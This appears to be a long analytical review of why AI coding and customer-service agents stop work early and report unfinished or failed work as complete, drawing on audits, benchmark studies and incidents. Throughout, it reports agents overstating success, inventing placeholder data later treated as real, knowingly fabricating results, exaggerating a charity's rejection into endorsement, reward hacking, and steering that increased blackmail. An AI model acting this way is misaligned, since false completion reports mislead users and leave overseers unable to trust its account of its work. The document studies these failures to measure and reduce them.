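In 2024, during a coding demonstration by Anthropic, Claude left its task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. This single event is weak evidence of boredom, because an agent that controls a browser can also leave its task after a wrong click. It looks like boredom because many people would rather look at Yellowstone than write code, but other agents have switched to duller activities. In the AI Village, for example, o3 abandoned a week of games to look for a spreadsheet.

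The second case comes from Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents real businesses to run. Its post *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) describes four stations, each run by a different model. Claude tried to quit, and said that it was not tired. This may have been an earlier version than Claude Opus 4.7, which was running the station when the post appeared on 13 May but had been out for less than a month.

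An agent that says it is "not tired" could still be bored, since people can stop wanting to continue a task without finding it hard to continue. It could just as well object to the job or be playing a radio host who walks out, and we can't tell which from the remark alone.

### The Claude Code audit

The best-documented case is an April 2026 complaint about Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, who leads AI work at the chip maker AMD. It drew on an audit of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April.

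Nolan calls this Laurenzo's audit, but the data seem to have come from another developer, Ben Vanik. Vanik (2026) published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and said that Claude had produced it from his data. Its closing note presents Claude Opus 4.6 as the author. A reader quoted the same note in a Hacker News thread about Laurenzo's complaint, *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*. So the model criticised in the audit also wrote it, for a user who already believed that quality had collapsed.

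The audit compares a "good" period with a "degraded" one:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals in reasoning, per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik also built a "stop hook", a small program that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. It searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue". If it found one, it blocked the stop and sent a correction, such as a message that sessions are unlimited and the agent should continue. It did this only once per turn so that the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop. According to the audit, the hook fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and never before that period.

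Most of these messages weren't about stopping. In 73 of them the agent attributed a failure to something other than its own changes, in 40 it asked permission to continue, and in 14 it called a fault a known limitation. Only 18 were classed as premature stopping, and another 4 gave the session's length as a reason to stop. These categories add up to 149 and the audit's daily counts add up to 176, so the total of 173 is unreliable too.

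The hook also matched words without checking the work. A correct statement that a fault was "pre-existing" would trigger it, as would an honest note about what remained for the "next session". The absence of earlier firings means little, because Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident and doesn't say when he installed the hook. The hook or the relevant phrases may not have been in place earlier.

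The comparison between the two periods also has problems. Based on the audit's percentages, the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, against about 14,900 in the degraded one. The number of files read per edit had already dropped from 21.8 in the first, partial week to 6.3 in the second, so the measure may depend heavily on the kind of work. Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more across ten projects in early March.

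Still, the behaviour probably changed, and Anthropic has confirmed that it altered the product. The audit attributes the change to a reduction in "thinking", the reasoning that Claude writes before it acts. Each block of thinking carries a signature whose length correlates closely with the length of the text (0.971), so Claude could estimate the amount of thinking even where the text was hidden. The median length fell from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February.

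Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that hiding the thinking changed only the display and may have misled Claude when it analysed the saved transcripts. This explanation can't account for the fall in February, when all the thinking was still visible. Cherny attributed that fall to two other changes. Opus 4.6 launched with "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think, and Claude Code later lowered the default "effort", a setting that balances thinking against speed.

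Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* followed later in April and named three causes, including the lower effort setting but not adaptive thinking. The dates show which changes could have affected the audit:

| Change | In effect | Overlap with the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking by default, with Opus 4.6 | From 9 February | Most of the period |
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | All the days on which the hook fired |
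| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April | Only the last week |
| Instruction to write less | 16–20 April | None |

The bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was meant to clear old reasoning once, to make these sessions cheaper to resume, but it kept clearing reasoning at every turn. The agent continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw it as forgetful and repetitive. But the bug arrived on 26 March, the day after the hook's last recorded firing, so it can't explain the laziness that Laurenzo described. Nolan's article lists the attempt to make Claude more concise among the causes of that laziness, but the dates rule this out too.

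So the effort setting is the only one of Anthropic's three causes that could explain the hook's firings. It can't explain the earlier decline, since files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February. Adaptive thinking fits that date better, but it arrived with a new model, and either could be responsible. The audit ended on 1 April, so it can't show whether the agent worked longer once Anthropic restored high effort.

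In a reply to another user, Cherny gave a further reason to suspect adaptive thinking. He had read five transcripts in which effort was set to high throughout. The agent wrote no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number. Its answers after long reasoning were correct. These errors were fabrications, not early stops, but they suggest that a model can skip reasoning on a turn that needs it.

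None of these changes made the work more monotonous. An agent that thinks less before it acts has less chance to notice that files remain, which is enough to make it look lazy. In the audit's closing note, Claude writes, "Please give me back my ability to think," but also that it can't tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply. Even the reasoning that a model writes as it works is an unreliable guide to its motives. In an Anthropic study quoted in the discussion under Cherny's first reply, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

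### Instructions and training that reward brevity

The instruction to write less did some harm, though too late to affect the audit. Anthropic had told Claude Code to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. It found no problem in several weeks of internal tests. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines from the instructions, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

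This is better evidence than a user's impression, because Anthropic could compare the same model with and without the line. However, the comparison measured coding quality, and a lower score doesn't show whether agents stopped early or made more mistakes. The line might cause early stops because an agent limited to 25 words between tool calls has little space to list what remains, which it might need to do in a job with 80 files.

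Training could have a similar effect. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that the people who grade models' answers tend to favour longer ones because they look thorough. Long answers cost more, so developers then train models to be concise, and if they go too far, the models do less than the user asked. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, also told Nolan that developers train models to solve problems without too much computation. Both accounts are plausible, but neither man gave measurements. Training a model to give short answers also needn't make it do less work, since an agent can repair all 80 files and report it in one sentence.

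### Context anxiety

An agent may also stop early because it underestimates how much space is left in its context window and tends to finish up when space is short. Developers call this "context anxiety", but an emotion isn't needed to explain the behaviour.

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that, when the company adapted its coding agent, Devin, to Sonnet 4.5, it was the first model they had seen that tracked its own context window. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. When it estimated that it was near the end of the window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room. A reminder at the start of the prompt didn't prevent this, so the engineers added another at the end.

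Cognition then had more success by enabling a version of the model with a million-token window while capping the agent's use at 200,000 tokens. The agent had no more usable room than before, yet it stopped rushing. Boredom wouldn't explain this, because the work was just as monotonous with the larger window. But Cognition gives no figures for how often the agent left tasks incomplete before and after the change, and the larger window may have changed something else about the model's behaviour.

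Anthropic saw the same problem in its tests of Sonnet 4.5 on long coding jobs. Compaction didn't solve it, but starting a new agent with an empty context and written notes about the remaining work helped. The behaviour largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and Anthropic stopped using these resets. Some users still saw something like it later. In the Hacker News thread about Laurenzo's complaint, one described a message from Claude that it had been "burning too many tokens".

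*Lost in Context* (2026) identified context anxiety from the meaning of what models wrote, then compared answers with and without it, accounting for the model and the complexity of the task. Accuracy was 15.3% lower with context anxiety, and correct answers were 54% longer. The paper treats the anxiety as the cause of the lower accuracy, but mistakes could also lead to the anxiety. A model that has made a mistake writes more, and a model that has written a lot has more reason to mention that it is running out of space. The longer answers are evidence against the simple explanation that these models were saving effort.

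Agents also sometimes discard context too soon. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) gave agents a tool to compact their own history and recorded how much of their token budget they had used when they first called it. When the prompt told them to consider compacting only at 85%, most waited until close to that point. Without that instruction, Kimi's median fell from about 84% to 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and Opus compacted at a median of 16%. The paper also calls this context anxiety, but notes that many models are trained to keep their context short, so the cause could be a learned habit rather than a mistaken belief about how much space is left. Compacting early isn't abandoning work, but each summary could omit the list of remaining tasks.

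### Shortcuts, monotony and playing a part

Bengio told Nolan that the laziness is a side effect of misalignment, where a model's behaviour departs from what its designers or users intended. He called it reward hacking, meaning that models take the easiest route despite their instructions. On this view, an agent skips work because results that looked finished often scored as well in training as results that were finished. Stuart Russell's case fits this explanation well, since the agent opened 11 of the 80 files and still delivered a full report. Many of the messages that Vanik's hook caught fit it less well. An agent that asks whether to continue admits that the job isn't done, so it gains nothing by deception, although graders may have rewarded it for checking with the user.

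A reward-hacking agent has learned to satisfy a check, so it should cut corners only where nobody will look, whereas a bored agent should lose interest whether or not anyone will look.

There is little direct evidence that monotony causes agents to abandon work. Anthropic reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills, but long tasks are usually repetitive too, and the report doesn't separate the effects of length and repetition. The Claude Haiku models that stopped working in *ReLiveGym* and *CoffeeBench* had repetitive jobs. But most models in *CoffeeBench* were never idle, so repetition alone isn't enough to make an agent stop.

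Where repetition does matter, the mechanism may be simpler than boredom. Gumaan's experiments showed that small models tend to reproduce actions that already appear in their prompt. If an agent has waited for three days in a row, the prompt contains three examples of waiting, which could make a fourth more likely. This could explain why an idle agent stays idle, but not why it first stopped.

An agent might also quit because that suits the character it is playing. Human writing includes many people who resign on principle or complain about pointless work, and a model can continue a story in which it is one of them. Anthropic compares the model to an actor whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. The radio job probably encouraged the agent to play a character more than a folder of files would, because a radio host is expected to have a personality. To test this, researchers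 could give the agent the same schedule and songs but tell it that it is playback software. If it then didn't try to quit, the role would be a better explanation than the monotony of the work.

### Emotion concepts inside the model

The actor comparison comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for emotions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Cognition had noticed context anxiety. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. For each word, they found a characteristic pattern, which they call an emotion vector.

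Researchers can steer a model by adding such a vector to its activity, or subtracting it, while the model works. According to the summary in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), steering changed Claude's preferences and increased reward hacking and blackmail. The same paper describes a search for emotion vectors in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main dimension along which the vectors differed correlated with how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are (up to 0.76 and 0.83). This suggests that such patterns aren't unique to Claude.

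The work makes a boredom-like state more credible, since it suggests that representations of emotions can influence what a model does. But the reported effects concern preferences, cheating and blackmail, and don't connect boredom to abandoning a task. They also don't show that the model feels anything. Anthropic says that these representations affect behaviour whether or not they correspond to feelings.

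To test boredom in the same way, researchers could build a vector from stories about bored characters and record its activation while an agent works through 80 files. A rise before the agent stopped early would suggest that boredom played a part, but the vector might also activate on any text about tedious work. They would therefore need to weaken the vector and see whether the agent worked for longer, then weaken an unrelated vector by the same amount to check that the change was specific to boredom.

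### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence so far comes from situations in which several things changed at once. A better experiment would keep the task fixed, to repair 80 files and list the changes, and vary three conditions independently:

- **Repetition.** The files are either nearly identical or varied in subject and format. They have to be equally long and equally hard, which researchers can check by having the agent repair each file alone in a fresh run.
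- **Stated remaining context.** The harness tells the agent that it has either little room left or plenty. In reality the window is large enough for the whole job in every run, so compaction never happens.
- **Length instruction.** The prompt either limits the agent to 25 words between tool calls or contains a harmless sentence of the same length.

This gives eight combinations, and the harness assigns each run to one of them at random. The outcome is the number of files the agent repaired, counted from the folder rather than from its closing message. A run counts as an early stop if the agent ends it with files still unrepaired that it can repair in a fresh run. An agent that fixes all the identical files with one script has saved effort without abandoning any work.

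If context anxiety is the cause, the agent should stop early more often when told it has little context left, even if the files vary. If brevity is the cause, it should stop early more often when given a word limit. If boredom is the cause, it should stop early more often when the files are identical, however much context it believes it has left. The causes may also combine. For example, an agent might tolerate identical files until it also believes it is running out of context.

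The experiment would need a fair number of runs. Suppose a condition raises the share of early stops from 20% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed on each side is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 78

With 80 runs on each side, the experiment needs 160 runs, or 20 for each of the eight combinations. The same 160 runs can test all three conditions because each condition divides them in half. A complete job takes about 240 tool calls, so the experiment would take up to 38,400. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take nearly four times as many runs, as would answering most questions about how the conditions combine.

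If identical files did cause more early stops, researchers would still have to distinguish boredom from other effects of repetitive text. They could interrupt some runs at file 40 and give the agent a different job of equal difficulty, leaving the first 40 files in the prompt. A bored agent should recover on the new job, while an agent made less coherent by the repetitive text should continue to do badly.

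Testing whether reward hacking is the cause requires one more comparison, in which some agents are told that a program will check every file and others are told that nobody will. If agents stop early only when they expect no check, monotony and a shortage of space are poor explanations.

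## Partial work reported as complete

Stuart Russell described to Fortune a case in which a user gave Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. According to Nolan, Claude replied that all 80 were done and supplied a full report to back this up. The user looked more closely and found that Claude had opened only 11.

Russell's anecdote describes another person's experience. The article doesn't identify the user or include a trace, so we can't tell whether compaction had removed the list of files, or what the report contained about the other 69. The agent might, for example, have run one search across the whole folder, which would be poor work but not the same as ignoring those files.

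The run's score also depends heavily on what one counts. It scores 0 on a test that requires all 80 files to be finished, and 100% by the agent's own report. Counting the files it opened gives 11/80, or about 14%, which may still be too high because opening a file doesn't repair it.

### What the closing message is based on

The model writes its closing message from its prompt, and the basic loop doesn't require it to open the folder first and count the repaired files. If it doesn't check, it has only the user's instruction, its own plan, the tool results still in the prompt, and a summary of anything the harness has removed.

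Plans and results can look very similar in a compacted prompt. Suppose an agent says it will fix the faults in all 80 files. It repairs 11, and then the harness compacts the run to "Task: fix faults in 80 files. Method: read, edit and check each one. Fixes include broken links and missing headers." This summary is true, but it doesn't show that the agent has only reached file 11. The model could then naturally report that it reviewed all 80 files and repaired links and headers, without any intention to deceive.

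Reports based partly on summaries are becoming normal in long jobs. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows through compaction.

An agent can also write a false report when nothing has dropped out of the prompt. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines runs in which an agent claimed success but the environment state showed failure. Some of these runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated personal apps for tasks such as payments and shopping. In the AppWorld runs, agents that falsely reported success tended to have made only calls that read data. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried to make the same change several times.

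A model can reason about its work and still miss the mistake. In customer-service tests, Qwen3-Max-Thinking used its reasoning to explain why the requested action should have worked, not to check the database. It then told the customer that the action had worked. Its reasoning in these cases averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models.

A coding agent can also report an expected result as if it had happened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create the tables and told the user that this ensured they would exist. After a restart, the user got the same errors. The agent then re-examined its code and found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit,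 but it had not tested its claim that the tables would exist.

A report can also mislead by leaving things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared how well an observer could answer questions about the state of a task using either the full record of the run or only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. Across 37 tasks, the observer did better with the full record by 40.7 percentage points. The agent revealed far more when asked directly than it did in its routine reports, so it could have included at least some of the missing information.

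### Weak checks and half-finished jobs

Some agents do check their work before reporting, but the check doesn't cover what the user needs. Christopher Meiklejohn is building a social app for live music, mostly with Claude. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a redesign of the app's festival pages. The agent ran automated tests, with 543 passes and no failures, and took screenshots that looked fine. Meiklejohn accepted the work and opened the live site. The banner at the top was a solid black rectangle, the cards that should have led to each festival didn't respond to clicks, and half the page didn't match the design.

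The test result was accurate, but evidently none of the 543 tests covered these faults. The same could happen with the 80 files if the agent's only check is a script that confirms every file still opens, because the 69 untouched files would pass along with the 11 repaired ones.

Sometimes an agent finishes part of a job and reports all of it as done. In an AI Village project where agents designed and took their own benchmark, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the agent wrote descriptions of documents instead of doing the work, and built interfaces for programs that had no working code behind them. Each of these looked like a completed test, so counting outputs would make the agent seem far more productive than it was.

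The OpenClaw agent Ash made a similar mistake when it wrongly reported that a secret email was gone. *Agents of Chaos* points out that such a statement does more harm than an ordinary wrong answer from a chatbot, because people and other agents may base later decisions on it. For example, an owner who believes the email is gone has no reason to delete it.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims by coding agents and also found that overstated success was the most common problem, at 69.3%. Others included misreported observations and wrong technical explanations. However, the researchers selected claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn, so the figure applies to errors that somebody caught. Users can probably catch a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation of why a feature works.

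### Invented data that later passes for real

Placeholder data is made-up content that fills a gap until the real content is available. Programmers often use it, and it does no harm as long as everyone remembers that it isn't real. When an agent uses it, that depends on the data being labeled as a placeholder in every summary of the run.

In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 got stuck while creating a Twitter account and proposed a made-up username and password. Tekofsky suggests that after a few rounds of memory compression, the agent would keep the username but lose the note that it was invented. Tekofsky found that o3 invented data and later treated it as real unusually often compared with the Village's other models, though the article gives no counts.

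This could easily happen with the 80 files. The agent might draft its table of changes at the start, entering "formatting fixed" for every file and intending to correct the entries as it goes. If a later summary keeps the table but doesn't say it was a draft, the table will appear to show that all 80 files were fixed.

Agents can also exaggerate a false claim as they pass it on. The Village's Claude agents wrote to charities to promote the benefits website they had built. AI Digest's history of the project mentions no replies, but Tekofsky found two from one charity, Heifer International, both rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the claim grew until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

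Opus had received one of the rejections itself and had understood it. The harness included Opus's memory in every prompt, and that memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof. Opus therefore had the correct information when it wrote the false emails, but it used the more flattering claim. Tekofsky found no stated intention to exaggerate in its reasoning.

### When an agent states that it will fabricate

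Agents sometimes write in their reasoning that they are going to make something up. The AI Village team looked for this in 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning. Tekofsky reports 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so, for example by reporting web addresses that didn't exist or actions it had never taken. Such cases are evidently hard to spot by watching. Before this review, Tekofsky had written that nobody had noticed one in the Village, although 16 models had by then run for dozens to hundreds of hours.

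The 64 cases amount to about 6 in every 10,000 summaries, but this isn't the rate of false reports. A summary may cover a step in which the agent reported nothing. More importantly, the team could count a falsehood only if the agent had stated its intention. When a Claude agent made up user numbers for a puzzle game, for example, it wrote in its reasoning only that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance". An agent that has lost the record that its data is a placeholder has no intention to state. The team also read summaries, which may leave out an intention stated in the full reasoning. So the review shows that agents sometimes fabricate knowingly, but not what share of false reports this explains.

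OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) states that in early testing, the first version of its coding agent, Codex, "would often falsely claim to have completed the task" when the task was extremely difficult or impossible, such as a request to change code that didn't exist. Nolan's article on this statement uses "sometimes" instead of "often".

Impossible tasks are useful for studying this problem. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that these tasks have no valid solution, so any success an agent reports must come from an unintended shortcut.

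OpenAI also trained the model in situations where, for instance, important files were missing or the task referred to a different project. It penalised the model for results that didn't match its actions and rewarded it for acknowledging what was missing. The share of test samples in which the agent correctly said it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% before this training to 85% afterwards.

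This suggests that false completion reports depend partly on what developers reward. But the test samples were synthetic and resembled the training situations, so the improvement may have been smaller in real projects. Even on these samples, the agent failed to give a correct admission in 15% of cases. OpenAI's statement also doesn't explain Russell's anecdote, because nothing in that story suggests the other 69 files couldn't be opened.

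### How often failed work is reported as done

The customer-service runs that Advani studied came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program checks the final state of the environment to decide whether each run succeeded. Of 9,876 runs by eight model families, 1,730 failed. In 45% of the airline failures and about 48% of the shop failures, the agent claimed success in its last message.

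Most claims of success were true, because most runs succeeded. The 616 false claims occurred in about 6% of all runs. But a user whose job has failed can't rely on the agent to report it. The agent clearly admitted failure in only 38% of the failed airline runs and 28% of the failed shop runs. The remaining messages were ambiguous.

The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the telecom tasks it was only 3%, possibly because the simulated customer could check the state independently and expose false claims before the conversation ended. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this and it had just 15 false claims.

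In the AppWorld runs, agents claimed success in 75.8% of 1,879 failures. They used older models, such as GPT-4o, and Advani excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no final status. Agents claimed success in 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest, the opposite of what one would expect if difficulty were the main cause.

In real coding sessions, false reports seem to be more common than users' complaints suggest. Yang and colleagues drew sessions at random from public logs, took one work report from each, and checked 435 of these reports against the session record that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%), about twice the rate of roughly 18 cases per 100 sessions that Tang and colleagues counted from developers' complaints. Part of the gap arises because Yang and colleagues also counted wrong technical explanations.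 The rest is probably false claims that developers overlooked or let pass.

When a developer challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the time the developer spent reading and thinking.

Two smaller records come from individual developers. One developer had two models attempt four tasks in a web browser, 20 times each, and used a program to check the page after every run. The table shows how many of the 20 runs failed even though the agent reported success.

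| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a website | 0 | 0 |
| Add elements until there are a given number | 18 | 20 |
| Operate controls that appear and disappear | 20 | 19 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 | 2 |

No agent reported failure in any of the 160 runs, although five of Mistral's attempts at the deletion task ran out of steps before it reported anything. Neither model did better on every task. The developer concludes that reliability depends on the combination of model and task, but the evidence is thin. With 20 runs per model on each task, a difference of one or two failures could easily be due to chance, and only the deletion task shows a clear gap. The results are also consistent with gpt-oss-120b being at least as reliable as Mistral on all four tasks. Nobody else has repeated the test, and the developer found and corrected several errors in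 the harness along the way.

In a variation on the login task, the developer ended the session halfway through, so that the login page came back. Mistral reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. This suggests that agents are more likely to report a failure when it is obvious, like a page that has reset, than when it is hard to see, like a count that is off by one.

The other record is Meiklejohn's log of notable failures by his coding agent. In 11 of the 22 incidents he logged in one week of spring 2026, and 16 of the 34 he logged the next week, the agent had claimed that something worked and he found that it didn't. He added 52 automatic safeguards over those two weeks, each in response to a particular incident, but the share of incidents involving a false claim stayed at about half.

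Each safeguard may have prevented repeats of the incident that prompted it, but the log wouldn't show this because it includes only failures that happened. It also doesn't record how many tasks the agent completed properly, so the rise from 22 to 34 could reflect more work or closer attention. The log covers one person and one project, though the work involved several versions of Claude.

### Status signals before the end of a run

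Agents make many statements about their progress before the closing message. Some harnesses ask the model for a status signal during the run and use it to decide whether to continue, so a wrong signal can end an unfinished job. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, in which an agent was supposed to raise a phone's data speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The agent measured 27.5 and declared the task done, so the harness stopped the run.

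To test such signals systematically, they added a rule to the benchmark's instructions requiring every message to the customer to end with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. Before reading each tag, they replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment to check which stage the task had actually reached.

In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag in more than 90% of cases before they had changed anything and in 87% to 89% once the task was complete, but in only 6% to 12% when it was partly done. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags at that point understated progress by marking a stage the task had already passed. The rest marked the task complete too early.

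GPT-6 Astra had a different weakness. After the researchers removed some extra formatting around its tags, all of them were correct mid-task, but only 48% were correct once the task was complete. The rest named an earlier stage. A harness that relies on these tags might keep an agent working on a finished job.

Wang and colleagues also built a more controlled test, StageIF, with 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support. In one example, the user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the agent must signal that the task is partly done. It might reply normally but omit the signal, or it might skip the reply and send the notifications immediately. Either way, it breaks the reporting rule without making a false statement, and in the second case it continues the task.

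These two failures were much more common in StageIF than wrong signals. For six of the seven models in the main test, correct signals were 29 to 89 percentage points less frequent before completion than after it. Wrong signals accounted for 13.6 points of failure just after the first action and less than 2 points at the other stages. Combining all three failures into one score would make these agents look far more prone to false reports than they were.

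False claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of cases across nine models when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The task as a whole was just as unfinished as before. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Perhaps the models took "completed" to mean that their own part was done. If so, an agent that hands 69 of its 80 files to a colleague might report the job as complete, and the owner would have to ask whether it meant the whole job or only its own part.

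Wang and colleagues then had eight models carry out the 12 scenarios in full, with a harness that used the signals to decide when to stop. Of the runs, 1.6% ended because the model claimed too early that it had finished, and 22.7% ended because a signal was missing.

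## Why benchmarks miss these failures

τ²-bench could show whether agents knew how far they had got only after researchers added a rule that made them report it. Most benchmarks have no such rule. Designers choose the parts of a benchmark to make attempts cheap and comparable, and those same choices can prevent a failure or keep it out of the score.

### The environment, the limits and the score

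A test that starts from a clean inbox can't show what an agent does in an inbox where it has already worked. Suppose an email agent runs every morning and answers the same old question from a customer each time. In a real inbox, every reply after the first is a duplicate. The test misses this because the question is unanswered at the start of every run, which makes each reply correct.

A grader can also miss duplicates within a single run, as it would have in the simulated invoice task. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, is stricter because it compares the final database with the expected one, so a second refund would fail the run. It would still miss a duplicate message to the customer, because the database doesn't include messages. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole run instead of only the final result. It also says that tests of agents that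 act on outside systems should cover recoverability, or how well things can be put right after a failure.

Step and time limits keep tests affordable, but they also end a loop before it becomes expensive. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) allowed five minutes for each customer-service task and ten for each general-assistant task. Under a five-minute limit, an agent that would have repeated one call all night gets the same failing score as an agent that was one step from finishing. A test that short also can't show an agent sleeping through three weeks of work, as one did in ReLiveGym.

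These limits also affect the scores of agents that don't loop. Amazon researchers found that timeout settings, network bandwidth and the reliability of the servers running the model could shift benchmark results by 5 to 10 percentage points (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*).

A single pass-or-fail score loses even more information. On the 80-file job, an agent that misjudges only the last file scores zero, and so does an agent that stops after file 11, whether or not it reports stopping early.

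Runs that pass a benchmark can also contain failures. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* describes an audit of three models' successful runs on τ-bench. In 27% to 78% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent breached procedure at least once, such as by misquoting a fee or telling the customer about an action it had never taken.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared τ-bench's scores with the opinions of people who had played the customer. These people rated as successful 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench had marked as failures and about 67% of the runs it had marked as passes. They rated the other 33% of passes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The score therefore barely predicted whether the customer would be satisfied.

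The people may have been wrong, since a customer can't see the database and may well call a run a success after being falsely told that a refund went through. The benchmark also contains errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in the other 24.

### Simulated and human users

A simulated customer is available at any hour and answers every question. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Two 2026 studies have since made this comparison on τ-bench.

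Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%, but lower with four models specially trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those four models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions.

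The simulated customers made the job easier by giving complete information early and staying polite when things went wrong. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and people used polite expressions in 15% of messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. When the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

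In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulation both underestimated and overestimated an agent's success with people. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent's overall success rate was close to that, at 45.2%, but the gap was larger at some difficulty levels. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

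Part of the first gap may come from how the researchers chose the hardest tasks. They picked tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, but it would probably have succeeded in some runs if the simulations had been repeated. This can't explain the drop on the moderately hard tasks.

The agent also failed differently with people. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of simulated tasks and in 7.6% to 13.3% of tasks with people, depending on the group. Seshadri and colleagues then examined 45 failed simulated conversations and 45 failed human ones to see who had caused each failure. They held the agent alone responsible in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones. The customer alone was responsible in 62.2% of the human ones, often through a misunderstanding or by following the instructions only in part. A developer who saw only the simulated failures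 might work on the agent's tool calls when the agent needed to ask customers clearer questions.

Neither study tested what happens when the user doesn't reply. The participants were there to complete a conversation, so none of them left a request for approval unanswered overnight. They were also playing a role and had no refund of their own at stake.

### Averages over repeated attempts

An agent that succeeds in 80% of attempts sounds dependable, but a user who gives it the same job every day needs it to succeed every time. The measure pass^k, pronounced "pass to the k", is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt has an 80% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is

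0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Here it would exceed 99.99%. It suits programming jobs, where tests can identify a correct attempt. It doesn't suit refunds, because an agent can't issue eight refunds and keep the best one.

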